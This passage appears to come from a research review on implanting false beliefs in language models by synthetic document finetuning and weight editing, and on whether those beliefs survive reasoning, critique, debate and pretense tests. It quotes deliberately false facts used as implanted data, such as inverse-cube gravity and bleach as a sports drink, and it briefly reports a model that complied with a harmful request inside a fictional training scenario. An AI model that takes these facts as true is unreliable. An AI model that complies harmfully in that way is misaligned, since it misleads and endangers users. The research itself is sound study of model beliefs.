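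Implausibility does not explain the loss either. Gao and colleagues also built FictBio, a dataset of realistic changes, such as an invented politician becoming the British prime minister. With reasoning, AlphaEdit succeeded on 17.5% of these edits, fewer than on the absurd ones, while ordinary fine-tuning on short answers succeeded on 96.5%. In this experiment, the method of implantation mattered far more than the plausibility of the fact. However, the fine-tuned model could repeat the new fact but seldom use it. With reasoning, it correctly answered 27.1% of MQuAKE-CF questions that need the edited fact as one step in a chain, against 14.2% for AlphaEdit.

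Researchers knew about this second weakness before reasoning models were common. In 2024, Hua and colleagues published ReCoE, a benchmark that requires a model to compare, count, sort or subtract counterfactual facts. When Gao and colleagues ran it on their edited Qwen3-32B, AlphaEdit's average fell from 41.8% without reasoning to 18.7% with it, even though working step by step ought to help on such questions.

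### What edited models write in their traces

In an earlier study, *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, He, Song and colleagues (2025) edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model that learned to reason from a larger model's outputs. They took 100 counterfactual facts from each of two datasets, applied one edit at a time, let the model write up to 1,024 tokens, and had a second model judge the answer. Most earlier work had used teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the target answer token by token and checks whether it would have predicted each one. A reasoning model doesn't write out its reasoning in that test, so it can score near 100% and still abandon the edit in normal use.

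After the model was edited with AlphaEdit, it gave the target answer for 43% of facts in the ZsRE dataset and 31% in WikiData. On paraphrased questions, the figures were 24% and 5%. When the researchers instead put the new fact in the prompt with worked examples, the model gave the target answer 94% of the time on ZsRE and 87% on WikiData, so it could reason with a false fact given in the prompt.

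He and colleagues sort the failures into three kinds and give transcripts, but they don't report how often each kind occurs. In the first, the model brings up conflicting knowledge in its trace. Asked for the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth, it starts with the implanted answer, Dagobert, then corrects itself to Clovis I. In the second, the model invents an explanation. The edit places the star Tau Herculis in a constellation called "Hornax", but the model concludes in its trace that Hornax must be the star's name and Hercules the constellation. In the third, the model stops addressing the question. After an edit about the name of Kanye West's child, it ends up discussing a character he supposedly played in a film.

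The paper describes edited models as reflecting outdated knowledge, but its four printed transcripts are messier than that, and only the one about Hercules ends on the true answer. Another involves Eteocles, the son of Oedipus, and the Frankish kings Clovis and Dagobert. The edit seems to have placed Eteocles among the Franks without settling who his father was. In the fourth, the model rejects an implanted spouse for the mythical king Atreus and then says that no spouse is on record. The implanted facts fail to hold in these cases, but whether that counts as reversion depends on what the unedited model would have answered, which the transcripts don't include.

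Their claim that edits work worse on reasoning models than on ordinary ones is also weaker than it looks. It rests on AlphaEdit's average score over four measures, which is 35.48 on an ordinary Llama model and 24.16 on the reasoning model. The first figure apparently comes from editing in the full ZsRE dataset and the second from 100 edits. On WikiData, the two models' scores are nearly equal, at 16.39 and 16.27.

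A 2026 conference paper from the same group, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, extends the 2025 benchmark. Its ZsRE results on the reasoning model are identical, and it describes the failures in nearly the same words, so the two papers amount to one experiment on this point. What it adds is further models and a theory of why edits do damage. A model's activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. If σₖ measures the variation along direction *k* over *n* samples, the typical size of the activation there is σₖ/√*n*. An edit that shifts the activation by *c*ₖ then has a relative effect of

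*R*ₖ = √*n* |*c*ₖ| / σₖ

With 10,000 samples and σₖ = 500, the typical size in direction k is 5, so a shift of 0.05 changes it by 1%. With σₖ = 1, the typical size is 0.01, and the same shift is five times that. Such distortions accumulate over repeated edits until the model fails.

This is a plausible account of why ROME scored zero on five sets of mathematics problems after 100 edits, but it doesn't explain much about reversion. AlphaEdit barely changed mathematical accuracy (53.47% before editing and 53.12% after 100 edits), and Ren and colleagues found no significant correlation between their distortion measure and AlphaEdit's performance. A model edited with AlphaEdit can still reason well, yet it loses the implanted fact. Ren and colleagues also report that AlphaEdit is sensitive to its settings and to the model's architecture, so better tuning might raise its scores on the reasoning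 model.

### Facts with several parts

Each of these edits changes one short statement. Slocum and colleagues used AlphaEdit on their longer facts, which they split into single-sentence claims that often made little sense alone. AlphaEdit did poorly in all their evaluations, often implanting one aspect or consequence of a fact without producing a coherent belief.

For the cake fact, the oven temperature, the frozen butter and the boiling water in the batter each become a separate edit with its own key, and nothing in the procedure connects them. A model could give 450°F when asked about the oven and still write a recipe with softened butter and a baking time that only makes sense at 350°F. If it reasoned about the recipe as a whole, the unedited parts would suggest the ordinary recipe. Slocum and colleagues did not run their long-reasoning experiment on AlphaEdit, so the direct evidence on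 reasoning traces comes from the single-statement edits above.

### Judging the whole trace

Most of these scores come from final answers, which can hide what happened during the reasoning. *CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also evaluates the reasoning trace. It tests multimodal models, which take images as well as text, and its main reasoning model is Vision-R1, with 7 billion weights. A typical item pairs a photograph of the central library of Mexico's national university with an edit stating that the building is Brasenose College, Oxford. The implanted fact therefore conflicts with an image in the model's input, whereas in the experiments above it conflicts with knowledge stored in the weights.

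The evaluation uses four measures. Schema Integrity is the share of outputs in the required format, a trace followed by an answer. Grounded Success requires the answer to match the edit and a judge model to confirm that the trace bases its answer on the edited fact. Edit Independence checks that an irrelevant edit has not leaked into the trace or the answer. The fourth, for questions with several steps, records whether the model carried the edited fact through the chain or reverted to what the image shows. Nearly every method scores almost perfectly under teacher forcing, but on Vision-R1 the gap between that score and Grounded Success reaches 99 points.

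Huang and colleagues identify three failure modes:

- **Structural collapse.** The edit destroys the model's ability to write a valid trace. Fine-tuning, LoRA and an editing method called WISE all brought the share of correctly formatted outputs on Vision-R1 to 0%.
- **Cognitive dissonance.** The trace acknowledges the edited fact, notes that the image contradicts it, and sides with the image. With the fact placed in the prompt, Grounded Success was 57.2% when the image was compatible with the edit and 10.8% when it was not.
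- **Shallow internalization.** The edit works only for the exact question. GRACE, which stores edits in an external table, scored 91.2% on the original question and 0.2% on a rewording (this on another model, Qwen2.5-VL).

The second of these is the closest to reversion. The paper attributes this to reasoning, since LLaVA-1.5, an older model without reasoning traces, barely changed between compatible and conflicting images (99.7% and 92.3%). But Qwen2.5-VL, which the paper also describes as lacking built-in reasoning, followed the fact in its prompt (23.7% and 6.1%) even less often than Vision-R1, so a model can evidently resist an implausible fact without writing out its reasons.

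These results are also hard to apply to direct weight edits because the tests did not include ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit. Another problem is that the numbers for structural collapse are hard to reconcile with the others. On Vision-R1, LoRA produced no correctly formatted traces, yet it reached 73.4% on a measure that requires the trace to support the answer. Perhaps the judge accepted reasoning outside the required format.

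Grounded Success also requires the trace to rely explicitly on the supplied fact, which is the opposite of what Sutradhar and Roger looked for. This makes it a good measure of whether a model follows a correction, but a poor one of belief. CRANE, the system that Huang and colleagues propose, retrieves the relevant fact at question time. Its training rewards traces in which the model acknowledges the contradictory image, uses a word such as "however", and commits to the fact. CRANE reached 96.9% Grounded Success on conflicting images, which shows that training can teach a model to override what it sees when told to.

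### Remedies that train through reasoning

If an edit fails because the model never learned to reason with the new fact, one remedy is to train it on reasoning that uses the fact. Gao and colleagues propose doing this with ordinary training rather than a direct edit. A language model first writes a short news-style story for each fact. For the claim that baseball began in Japan, the story reports the discovery of rulebooks from 1630. The model to be trained then generates questions that need the new fact as an intermediate step, such as asking for the slogan of the company that a newly appointed executive runs. A copy of this model, given the story, answers the questions, and the model is trained to match the copy's outputs, in most cases without being given the story.

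The experiments varied the type of training question and whether the student learned from the copy's full reasoning traces or only its final answers. These are the results on the counterfactual dataset when the trained model reasoned before answering.

| Training questions | Student learns from | Recalls the fact (%) | Uses it in a chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Answers only | 75.5 | 41.8 |
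| Direct | Reasoning traces | 99.4 | 60.8 |
| Multi-step | Answers only | 72.3 | 43.6 |
| Multi-step | Reasoning traces | 97.9 | 83.0 |

Training on traces protected recall, adding about 25 points with either kind of training question. Multi-step training questions made little difference when the student was trained only on answers, but added 22 points on chain questions when it was trained on traces. The model trained on answers to multi-step questions had scored 89.0% on chain questions without reasoning, so reasoning cut its accuracy by more than half. In one trace, it recalls the implanted claim that Harry Kendall Thaw, an American heir who died in 1947, was married to the Indian film director Vishal Bhardwaj, then labels the claim fictional and reverts to its earlier knowledge. Llama 3.1 70B, which writes much shorter traces, lost only 6.5 points from reasoning after the same kind of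 training (84.8% to 78.3%). This is some evidence that longer reasoning makes reversion more likely, although the two models differ in other ways.

The trace-trained model does well on facts that flatly contradict strong prior knowledge, the relevant test here. Its 82.8% success rate on reworded question templates suggests that it had not just memorized the training questions. Its reasoning traces are weaker evidence than an SDF model's would be, because it was trained to write reasoning that relies on the fact. For the realistic facts in FictBio, training on traces gave only 58.3% accuracy on questions that combine several new facts, compared with 99.0% after training on answers alone. The trace-trained model also reused steps from its training traces that had nothing to do with the question.

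The stories mattered as well. When the copy saw only a bare statement of the fact, it remarked in some traces that the user wanted it to go along with a claim that conflicted with the real world. A student trained on such traces learned to treat the fact as a temporary instruction. Sutradhar and Roger had to penalize the same behavior when their models cited the tag.

*Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents CoT2Edit, a method that keeps new facts in a searchable store instead of the model's weights. The model is trained once, first on worked examples of reasoning from a supplied fact and then with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers in the right format. After that, the system retrieves a stored fact into the prompt when a question needs it. On CounterFact, a benchmark of false facts, Qwen3-14B gave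 the edited answer 99.0% of the time, compared with 61.7% for the same setup without the training.

This works for keeping a model up to date, but it provides little evidence about whether an implanted fact survives reasoning, because the false fact lasts only as long as the system supplies it, as with a system prompt. Fu and colleagues do not separate facts by how strongly they contradict what the model knows, or measure how often a trace goes back to the old answer. They also report 97.7% for AlphaEdit on the MQuAKE benchmark, which is close to what Gao and colleagues measured when their model answered without reasoning and far above the 35.5% they found when it reasoned first.

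## Instructions to doubt, critique and debate

Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to find a mistake, but it doesn't add a reason to look for one. Slocum and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the same instruction to think critically at every reasoning length. Its belief rate stayed flat as the reasoning got longer, but this is weak evidence about the effect of a stronger reason to doubt. They varied the reason to doubt in separate tests on Llama 3.3 70B, using all 24 facts and all three methods of implanting them.

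The tests use the same open-ended questions and grader as the ordinary belief rate, and add one of three challenges:

1. The researchers tell the model in its system prompt that it was just finetuned on something false, and that it should answer from "common sense and first principles".
2. They show the model a text that assumes the implanted fact and ask what is false in it.
3. They have Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact over four turns of conversation and point out contradictions that the fact causes.

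| Challenge | Model trained with SDF | Model with the fact in its system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about false training | Belief rate falls slightly | Belief rate falls substantially |
| Finding the error in a text | Usually misses it, except on the least plausible facts | Gives up the fact much more readily |
| Four turns of debate | Keeps the fact in most classes and often argues back | Often abandons the fact |

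The challenges had little to take away from the AlphaEdit models, which seldom held a coherent version of the fact in the first place.

Beliefs implanted with SDF reverted mainly in the egregious class and mostly held in the other three. Of those three, the subtle and before-cutoff facts are better evidence that implanted beliefs hold, because the model had a true answer to go back to. On after-cutoff facts, the model may just be following its own guess.

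### Telling a model that it holds a false belief

The transcripts about the Kansas abortion amendment show how differently the three methods respond to the warning. Asked whether the amendment passed, the SDF model answers that it did, by 52% to 48%, and attributes this to "verified information". The prompted model answers that voters rejected it, and uses the amendment's real name, Value Them Both, instead of "Value the Unborn", the name invented for the universe context. The AlphaEdit model also returns to the true result.

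Slocum and colleagues strengthened the warning in stages. They first asked the model to scrutinize its knowledge, then added that some of its recent answers had supported a false belief, and finally that it had been finetuned to believe something false and should cross-examine even its deepest beliefs. The added details lowered belief slightly in the SDF models and a great deal in the prompted ones. Putting the request in the user's message lowered belief a little more than putting it in the system prompt, mainly in the prompted models.

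They also tried telling the model how SDF works. They pasted the text of Wang and colleagues' original write-up into the system prompt of models that already held an implanted fact, and separately trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of that text before implanting anything. Neither method lowered belief in the implanted facts. The researchers had removed references to their test facts from the text, so a model could learn that people implant false beliefs but not which of its own beliefs to suspect.

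That missing information probably explains much of the result. When the researchers asked SDF models to name the false information they had recently been trained on, models trained with the document tag and the web pages could almost never do it in a single answer. Models trained without those precautions sometimes could, but they named the implanted subject about as often when asked for recently learned *true* information. The subject seems to come up because training made it prominent, and nothing indicates that the model treats it as doubtful. Still, in the Kansas test the SDF model keeps its answer even though the warning comes just before a question about Kansas, which is a fairly strong hint about which belief to doubt.

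### Critique, argument and evidence

A request for critique directs the model to a particular claim. In one version of the test, the model first answered a question in line with the implanted fact, and the researchers then asked it to identify any falsehoods in its answer and answer again. This reduced belief substantially for egregious facts but much less for the others. The model was sometimes better at finding the error when told that a different model had written the text than when told that the text was its own.

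In the Kansas transcript, the SDF model responds to the request for an error by questioning the wrong claim. It confusedly questions whether a six-week abortion ban was still blocked in court, then repeats that the amendment passed. The prompted model, given a similar text, answers that 59% of voters rejected the amendment. A model asked for an error will usually name one, and its prior knowledge seems to influence which statement it picks.

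The debates are harder to interpret because their difficulty depends on the opponent's arguments. In the Kansas debate with the SDF model, Claude never states that voters rejected the amendment. It argues that a four-point margin is too narrow for such immediate legal consequences, which one could also say about a real vote. The SDF model concedes that the situation is complex but defends its account with details from the universe context, such as high turnout in rural counties. Similar arguments lead the prompted model to apologize and call its account problematic, although it never says that the amendment failed. A grader could reasonably label that answer ambiguous and so drop it from the belief rate.

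Slocum and colleagues also confronted SDF models with real-world facts incompatible with the implanted one. The models kept the implanted fact and tried to reconcile the two, often with vague phrases about the need for a nuanced understanding.

Evidence weakened the implanted belief far more than argument did. When the researchers placed the model in a fictional agent setup where its web search had just returned the full true universe context, its belief in the implanted fact fell substantially. They then gave the unmodified model search results that supported the false version. For most classes of fact, it moved toward the falsehood about as far as the SDF model had moved toward the truth. Both models were following an authoritative document, so the drop is not good evidence that the SDF model had retained the true answer. This still matters if an implanted fact is meant to last, because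 an agent with a browser could find such a document by itself. The true universe context had the weakest effect as a system prompt and the strongest as a search result. Its effect was in between when a user cited it, whether more or less confidently.

### The inverse-cube law

One egregious implanted fact is that Newton discovered the gravitational force between two masses to be *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*³, where *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The true law has *r*² in place of *r*³. The SDF model uses the false law when it solves physics problems, but it can recognize it as false when Slocum and colleagues ask it to critique a text that states the law.

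When a satellite moves twice as far from a planet's center, the true law gives a quarter of the force and the implanted inverse-cube law gives an eighth. To calculate the change, the model has to recall a formula and substitute 2. The training documents have made it recall the inverse-cube formula, and nothing in the problem gives it a reason to check.

A critic of the cubic law has many ways to refute it. Three examples:

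- With the usual value of *G*, the cubic formula puts the weight of a 70 kg person at the Earth's surface at about a ten-thousandth of a newton, when the real figure is about 690 newtons.
- The units don't work, since *G* has the units that make the square version come out as a force.
- Orbits would have the wrong periods. For a circular orbit, *v*²/*r* must equal the gravitational acceleration, which under the cubic law is *k*/*r*³ for some constant *k*. That gives *v* = √*k*/*r*, and the period 2π*r*/*v* grows as *r*². Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year would last about 27 Earth years. It actually lasts 11.9, which is what the inverse-square law predicts.

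The model may not do any of these calculations. It has read the correct law in many physics texts, and recognizing it could be enough when the task is to judge the formula instead of using it. For the Kansas vote, there is nothing to calculate and the model has seen far less text about it, so it has less to recall when asked for a critique.

This is a case of reversion, but longer reasoning does not cause it. A model can assert the implanted fact, and even apply it correctly, while keeping enough prior knowledge to reject it when asked. Whether such a model believes the inverse-cube law is a separate question.

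### Why plausibility predicts what survives

The four classes of fact are rough labels, so Slocum and colleagues compared two ways to measure the plausibility of the 24 facts before any training. In the first, they asked the unmodified model to rate each false fact from 1 (inconceivable) through 5 (false but conceivable) to 10 (true). These ratings were a fairly weak predictor of how well SDF implanted each fact.

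The second measure does not depend on what the model reports about itself. The researchers gave the unmodified model multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option, and recorded the probability it assigned to each. For each fact, the measure is roughly

*s* = mean of log [ *P*(false) / (*P*(false) + *P*(true)) ]

They then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict the belief rate after SDF from *s*. For most of their tests, *r*² was near 0.6, so the curve accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts.

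The log probability probably does better because it separates facts that a rating lumps together. A model might rate two claims as 1 even though it gives one a probability of 1% and the other 0.001%, which is much further from being believed. This difference can decide which beliefs revert. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training adds 14 to the log-odds of any false fact and an instruction to critique subtracts 4. The model would then give the first claim a probability above 99% and the second about 18%.

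| | Subtle fact | Egregious fact |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 2% | 0.001% |
| Log-odds before training | −3.9 | −11.5 |
| Log-odds after training | 10.1 | 2.5 |
| Probability on a direct question | over 99.9% | 92% |
| Log-odds when asked to critique | 6.1 | −1.5 |
| Probability when asked to critique | 99.8% | 18% |

A researcher who only asked direct questions would conclude that training had implanted both facts. The egregious fact has much less margin, so a challenge that barely affects the subtle one overturns it. The model in this example is simplified, and real training need not add the same amount to every fact, but it reproduces what happened with gravity.

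There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the 0.6. With only 24 facts, its 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.8 if it is treated as an ordinary squared correlation. Some of the relationship may also come from facts the model half accepted before training, since these would score well afterward even if the training did very little.

### A model that only pretends

All of these scores would mislead if the model were role-playing. The forum post that tested the false claim about honey spoiling makes this objection, which its author reached while trying to strengthen a weak baseline, an ordinary system prompt stating the claim. That prompt scored poorly on three of the four standard measures. Adding ten worked examples built on common misconceptions helped on open-ended questions. When the author replaced the misconceptions with absurdities, such as Alexis de Tocqueville having been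 the first US president, the prompted model beat the author's SDF model on all four measures. The absurd examples apparently worked by signaling that the model should play along, so the author told it to pretend. This produced the perfect scores, which barely changed when the author also put the true fact in the system prompt.

The objection matters most for researchers improving a method of implanting beliefs. If they keep whichever version scores best, they may select for a model that role-plays well. The objection matters less for measuring the beliefs of an ordinary model, since nobody has asked that model to pretend.

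Slocum and colleagues prompted Llama with a false universe context, told it the context was false, and instructed it to pretend the context was true and answer all questions accordingly. Unlike the pretending model in the honey test, theirs stopped pretending when also told to scrutinize its own reasoning.

The added instructions probably explain most of the disagreement. A true fact in the system prompt doesn't cancel an instruction to pretend, since a model can believe that honey keeps and still say that it spoils while playing a part. An instruction to give its actual beliefs does conflict with the instruction to pretend, so the model has to choose between them. Other differences may also have contributed. The honey test used one short claim, while Slocum and colleagues used long universe contexts, and their prompt openly labeled the fact as false.

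The scrutiny test therefore helps rule out one specific alternative, that the model is playing a role because its prompt asks it to. SDF models' prompts contain no such request, and telling the models to drop any act barely changed their answers on most facts. This is good evidence that they are not doing what the pretending model does. It is weaker evidence against a role that the model learned during training and doesn't recognize as one, although Slocum and colleagues' experiments with training models to pretend suggest that a role learned that way tends to stay in the role-playing setting.

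### The bleach test

The honey post proposed using harm to tell belief from pretense. Developers train models not to help people hurt themselves. So a model that is only pretending to believe a false fact should stop when the pretense would injure someone, whereas a model that believes it would see no danger.

The author tested this with the claim that bleach makes an effective sports drink. Claude would not write the documents, so the author got help from Qwen, then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 of them for three passes. The test questions resembled ordinary requests from users who clearly planned to drink undiluted bleach. The danger had to be very obvious, because the unmodified Llama would keep pretending if the bleach was diluted or the user's plan was a little unclear.

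The author expected the SDF model to score high and every other version to score low, but the results did not fit that prediction. One possible reason is that SDF had only taught the model a role. A commenter who had worked on SDF experiments offered a simpler explanation, that the model had never learned the fact well. Its scores on two free-response measures were already very low before any question of harm came up. The commenter guessed that the documents were at fault and suggested filtering out any that contradicted the fact or didn't refer to it.

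This reply is persuasive, because a test of whether a belief survives pressure can't show much if the model doesn't hold the belief. The choice of fact is also a problem, since safety training alone could make a model refuse to recommend drinking bleach, whatever it believes about bleach. The commenter's other suggestion avoids this by choosing a fact that is harmless until someone combines it with something else. The example was the claim that uranium is lighter than air, followed by the question of whether it is safe to jump off a building on a uranium surfboard.

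Slocum and colleagues tested their own implanted facts in scenarios where a wrong answer would cause real harm. On subtle and before-cutoff facts, the pretending model agreed with the implanted fact much less often than the SDF model did. The bleach experiment was meant to detect this pattern, which appeared here in the classes where SDF works well. The bleach claim is closer to the egregious class, where SDF models often fail milder challenges too.

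However, a harmful request may not always make a model stop pretending. In the honey post, DeepSeek-R1 received a prompt from earlier research that describes a fictional training program at Anthropic, and it complied with the harmful request that followed. It still complied when a tag was added to mark the scenario as fiction, and it noted in its reasoning that the setting was fictional. Such a model could pass a harm test while still pretending.

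### Push-back on a fact in the prompt

Prompt-conditioned SDF trains one model to believe whatever fact appears in a tag in its prompt. These beliefs give way more easily than those implanted by ordinary SDF. In the first of two tests, Sutradhar and Roger used questions that take the true version of the fact for granted. If the tag contains the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, the question might be about the best ferry routes for seeing its skyline from the water. A model that believes the tag's claim has to contradict the user. Ordinary SDF did better on this test in every class of fact, and reinforcement learning made the prompt-conditioned model slightly worse.

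The second test is a conversation with three user turns:

1. The user states the claim and asks whether it is accurate.
2. The user asks if the model is sure, because reliable sources and common knowledge contradict it.
3. The user reports having checked authoritative references that state the opposite, and tells the model to correct itself.

The model passes only if it asserts the false fact at the start and still asserts it after both rebuttals. Reinforcement learning raised scores on this test, but ordinary SDF models still did better. Egregious facts and after-cutoff facts were among the lowest-scoring. The model tends to attribute after-cutoff facts to the tag.

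In a separate run with 80 facts and four conversations per fact, the original model held the false fact in 0.6% of conversations, the prompt-conditioned model in 47%, and the version with reinforcement learning in 55%. All three had the same fact in the same tag, so training clearly did more than supply the claim. The 8-point gain from reinforcement learning is less certain, because conversations about the same fact are not independent.

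These rebuttals are also weak because they mention authoritative sources without giving the correct fact or any evidence for it, and models often face users who are wrong. When the tag claims that Netflix was founded in 1998, a year late, the prompt-conditioned Qwen3-8B keeps answering through both rebuttals that reputable sources confirm the date. A more specific challenge can lead a model to invent an explanation. An OLMo 2 model with 7 billion weights, trained the same way, was given the false claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. Asked a question citing Apple's own history page, which gives Cupertino in 1976, it answered that people confuse the two because Apple rebranded its Cupertino offices as its global headquarters in 2006.

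## From training documents to conversation and practical tasks

SDF trains a model on documents, plain running text like its pretraining data, but people use the model in chat, as turns between a user and an assistant. A fact the model learned from articles about baking might not affect its answer when a user asks for a recipe. The model would then give 350°F without a long reasoning trace or a challenge from anyone. That would also be reversion, though reasoning would not have caused it. The fact might also transfer only partly, so that the model answers 450°F to a direct question but still programs an oven for 350°F.

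### Word associations and usable facts

Fine-tuning can teach a model which words go together without teaching it the fact that connects them. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024) tested this on 20 pairs of invented facts, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and that Copperton is famous for its lion. The researchers trained each model on either a direct text, which stated each fact in ten wordings, or an indirect text, which implied the facts without stating them. For example, an indirect passage might color Copperton green and two other cities red and blue, then say that the capital of Andoria is green. Copperton appears beside Andoria no more often than the other two cities do, so to predict the word "green" the model has to know which city is the capital.

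These are the percentages of correct answers from Llama 3 with 8 billion weights.

| Question | Direct text | Indirect text |
|---|---|---|
| Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100 | 100 |
| The same question as multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 |
| Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Which of two cities' famous animals runs faster? | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for? | 38.8 | 92.5 |

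After the direct text, the model could recite the fact but often failed to pick it from a list. The version with 70 billion weights did no better (42.5% on multiple choice). Zhang and colleagues also compared how likely each model was to produce the capital after a statement and after its denial:

negation ratio = *P*(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / *P*(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

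A model that has learned the fact should give a ratio well above 1. After the direct text, the ratio was almost exactly 1 in all three models tested, so the word "not" made almost no difference.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) describes a related limit, in which a model fine-tuned on "B's mother is A" may be unable to say who A's son is. One remedy in the study is to have a model draw inferences from the statements in its prompt, then add those inferences to the training data. SDF does something similar, because its documents come from a universe context that spells out consequences. A model that has connected 450°F baking with wear on ovens can more easily predict an article about oven repairs in a world where cakes are baked at that temperature. Training on such documents makes transfer more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

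### How far SDF facts carry over

Slocum and colleagues asked their test questions in chat format, so a high belief rate on open-ended questions already shows that the fact has crossed from documents to conversation. They also wrote three tests that call for the fact without asking about it:

- **Downstream tasks.** The model does a job to which the fact is relevant, such as writing code for a smart oven or a web page with a baking recipe.
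- **Causal implications.** The model answers a question about a consequence of the fact, such as what safety rules about heat a commercial bakery needs.
- **Fermi estimates.** The model makes a rough calculation that depends on the fact through several steps. The maintenance budget of a bakery depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

On downstream tasks, SDF models used the implanted fact at high rates for every class of fact except egregious ones. The implanted facts also affected their answers to the more indirect questions. For example, a false law of gravity changed one model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit models mostly failed to use their facts. Models with the fact in the system prompt did well on all three tests, even though they readily gave it up when challenged. Using a fact in a task is therefore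 not good evidence of firm belief.

Questions can also help the model by hinting at the implanted fact. In one downstream task, a user asks for repairs to a trading algorithm. The SDF model that learned about the Fibonacci sequence cites the fictional Dr. Marconi and builds her findings into its code. The AlphaEdit model proposes alerts at Fibonacci price levels, a charting technique that real traders use, but doesn't mention the invented research. The user had already written that traders seem to cluster their orders around certain "percentage-based retracement levels", which is close to stating the implanted fact. A task like this measures whether the model applies the fact after a strong hint, and is less informative about whether the model would think of it unaided.

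The language results are harder to explain as memorized wording. All the training documents were in English, but when Slocum and colleagues translated their open-ended questions into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, the SDF models agreed with the implanted facts as often as they had in English. A model that had learned only English word sequences would have had little basis for agreeing with those facts in Korean.

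The effects of training on false documents can also spread further than intended. Sutradhar and Roger tested whether models could still tell real things from invented ones by giving them prompts such as "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is" and measuring the probability that they continued with "real". They averaged this over 24 real names and subtracted the average over 24 fictional ones, so a score of 1 means perfect discrimination and 0 means none. Ordinary SDF models largely lost this ability, while the prompt-conditioned model kept most of it. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics barely changed for either. An SDF model may therefore fail to revert partly because it has become worse at recognizing invented things in general, largely regardless of how well it learned any one fact.

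### Varied documents

Much of this generalization comes from variety in the documents. When Slocum and colleagues used more distinct prompts to generate the corpus, their models did better on indirect use, while direct answers hardly changed. A model can predict a corpus of paraphrases well by learning a limited set of word sequences, as it can with the direct text that Zhang and colleagues used. This works less well for a corpus of textbooks, memos and repair manuals.

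Variety in form seems to matter separately from the number of documents a model trains on. When Slocum and colleagues kept the amount of training constant but repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 once, models believed the more plausible facts about as strongly. Belief in egregious facts weakened. For example, belief in the claim that programmers use an "ignore below" comment fell from 80% to 50% on open-ended questions. Plain explanatory text about the universe context also worked less well than documents, even with the same total number of tokens.

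Replacing fictional people and institutions in the documents with well-known real ones, or removing them, made no difference to belief. Belief was much stronger when the documents were consistent with the universe context and clearly restated its claims. Rewriting technical language in everyday terms lowered belief on some tests, mainly Context Comparison, which uses highly technical universe contexts. Slocum and colleagues are cautious about this result because the rewriting also made many documents more generic. It may still be weak evidence that a fact carries over better when the test resembles the training text.

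### What the document tag does

Slocum and colleagues masked the fixed tag at the head of each synthetic document, so the model received no training signal for predicting it. To see why this limits unprompted mentions, suppose a document consists of the tokens *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on. Without a tag, training raises

*P*(*x*₁) · *P*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) · *P*(*x*₃ | *x*₁, *x*₂) · …

Many documents mention the implanted fact near the start, so the model lowers its error by favoring that subject before it has read anything. This tendency then shows up in unrelated conversations. With the tag, every term is conditional on it, and the opening term becomes *P*(*x*₁ | tag). The model can learn to start writing about cakes when it sees the tag and behave as usual otherwise. Later terms depend mostly on the document. Once a text reaches the temperature bakers recommend, "450" is a good prediction with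 or without the tag.

The tag and the web pages reduced unprompted mentions of the fact with little effect on belief, although the models still raised the subject somewhat more often than the unmodified model did. Belief fell when Slocum and colleagues trained on the tag instead of masking it, especially on Context Comparison and causal implications. They also tried masking a summary of the document, its first third, or a question the document might answer. Some of these alternatives lowered belief, and the simple tag gave a good balance between preserving belief and reducing unprompted mentions.

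However, a model that rarely mentions an implanted fact unprompted may also fail to use it when it is needed. In early experiments for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), SDF reliably implanted beliefs as measured by direct questions, but the models often did not use them on downstream tasks. The researchers then dropped both the tag and the web pages. They accepted that this might make the belief slightly easier for models to identify as implanted, but their transcripts contained no clear case of a model suspecting this. Their corpora, at about 4,600 documents and 10 million tokens per universe context, were also smaller than those of Slocum and colleagues, so the tag may not be the only reason the models failed to use the beliefs.

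A model that writes the old value, 350°F, into an oven controller may have weighed the implanted fact against the old one, or may never have considered the implanted fact. Only the first case is reversion, but the final code looks the same in both. A reasoning trace can help to tell them apart. Success on a task can also mislead. If the training documents show AI models following a convention, a trained model may simply imitate those models, as the reward-seeking study points out.

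### Direct answers that change while behavior does not

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (ICML 2026) offers evidence against broad transfer. The researchers trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The models' sentiment changed on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones or on downstream tasks. They separately trained models on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative opinions. These shifts also weakened on questions further from the training data, but they did affect a downstream task that measured gender bias. The researchers conclude that training on stated preferences carries over to actions more readily than training on facts in documents.

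The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of format because the two experiments also differ in subject. Political opinions may be more relevant to gender bias than facts about factory farming are to the tasks in the other experiment. The measurements also differ from those of Slocum and colleagues. Their smart oven task requires the model to set a temperature, so the model can hardly complete it without acting on either the implanted belief or the original one. But a model can know that factory farms are cruel and still do most tasks as before.

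Still, the result fits with the failures in the reward-seeking study and gives good reason not to assume that the success in Llama 3.3 70B will extend to every kind of belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that how much a belief depends on context probably has more to do with its content than with how the model acquired it. If so, a convention about ovens and a view about farming could behave very differently after identical training.

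### Training on conversations

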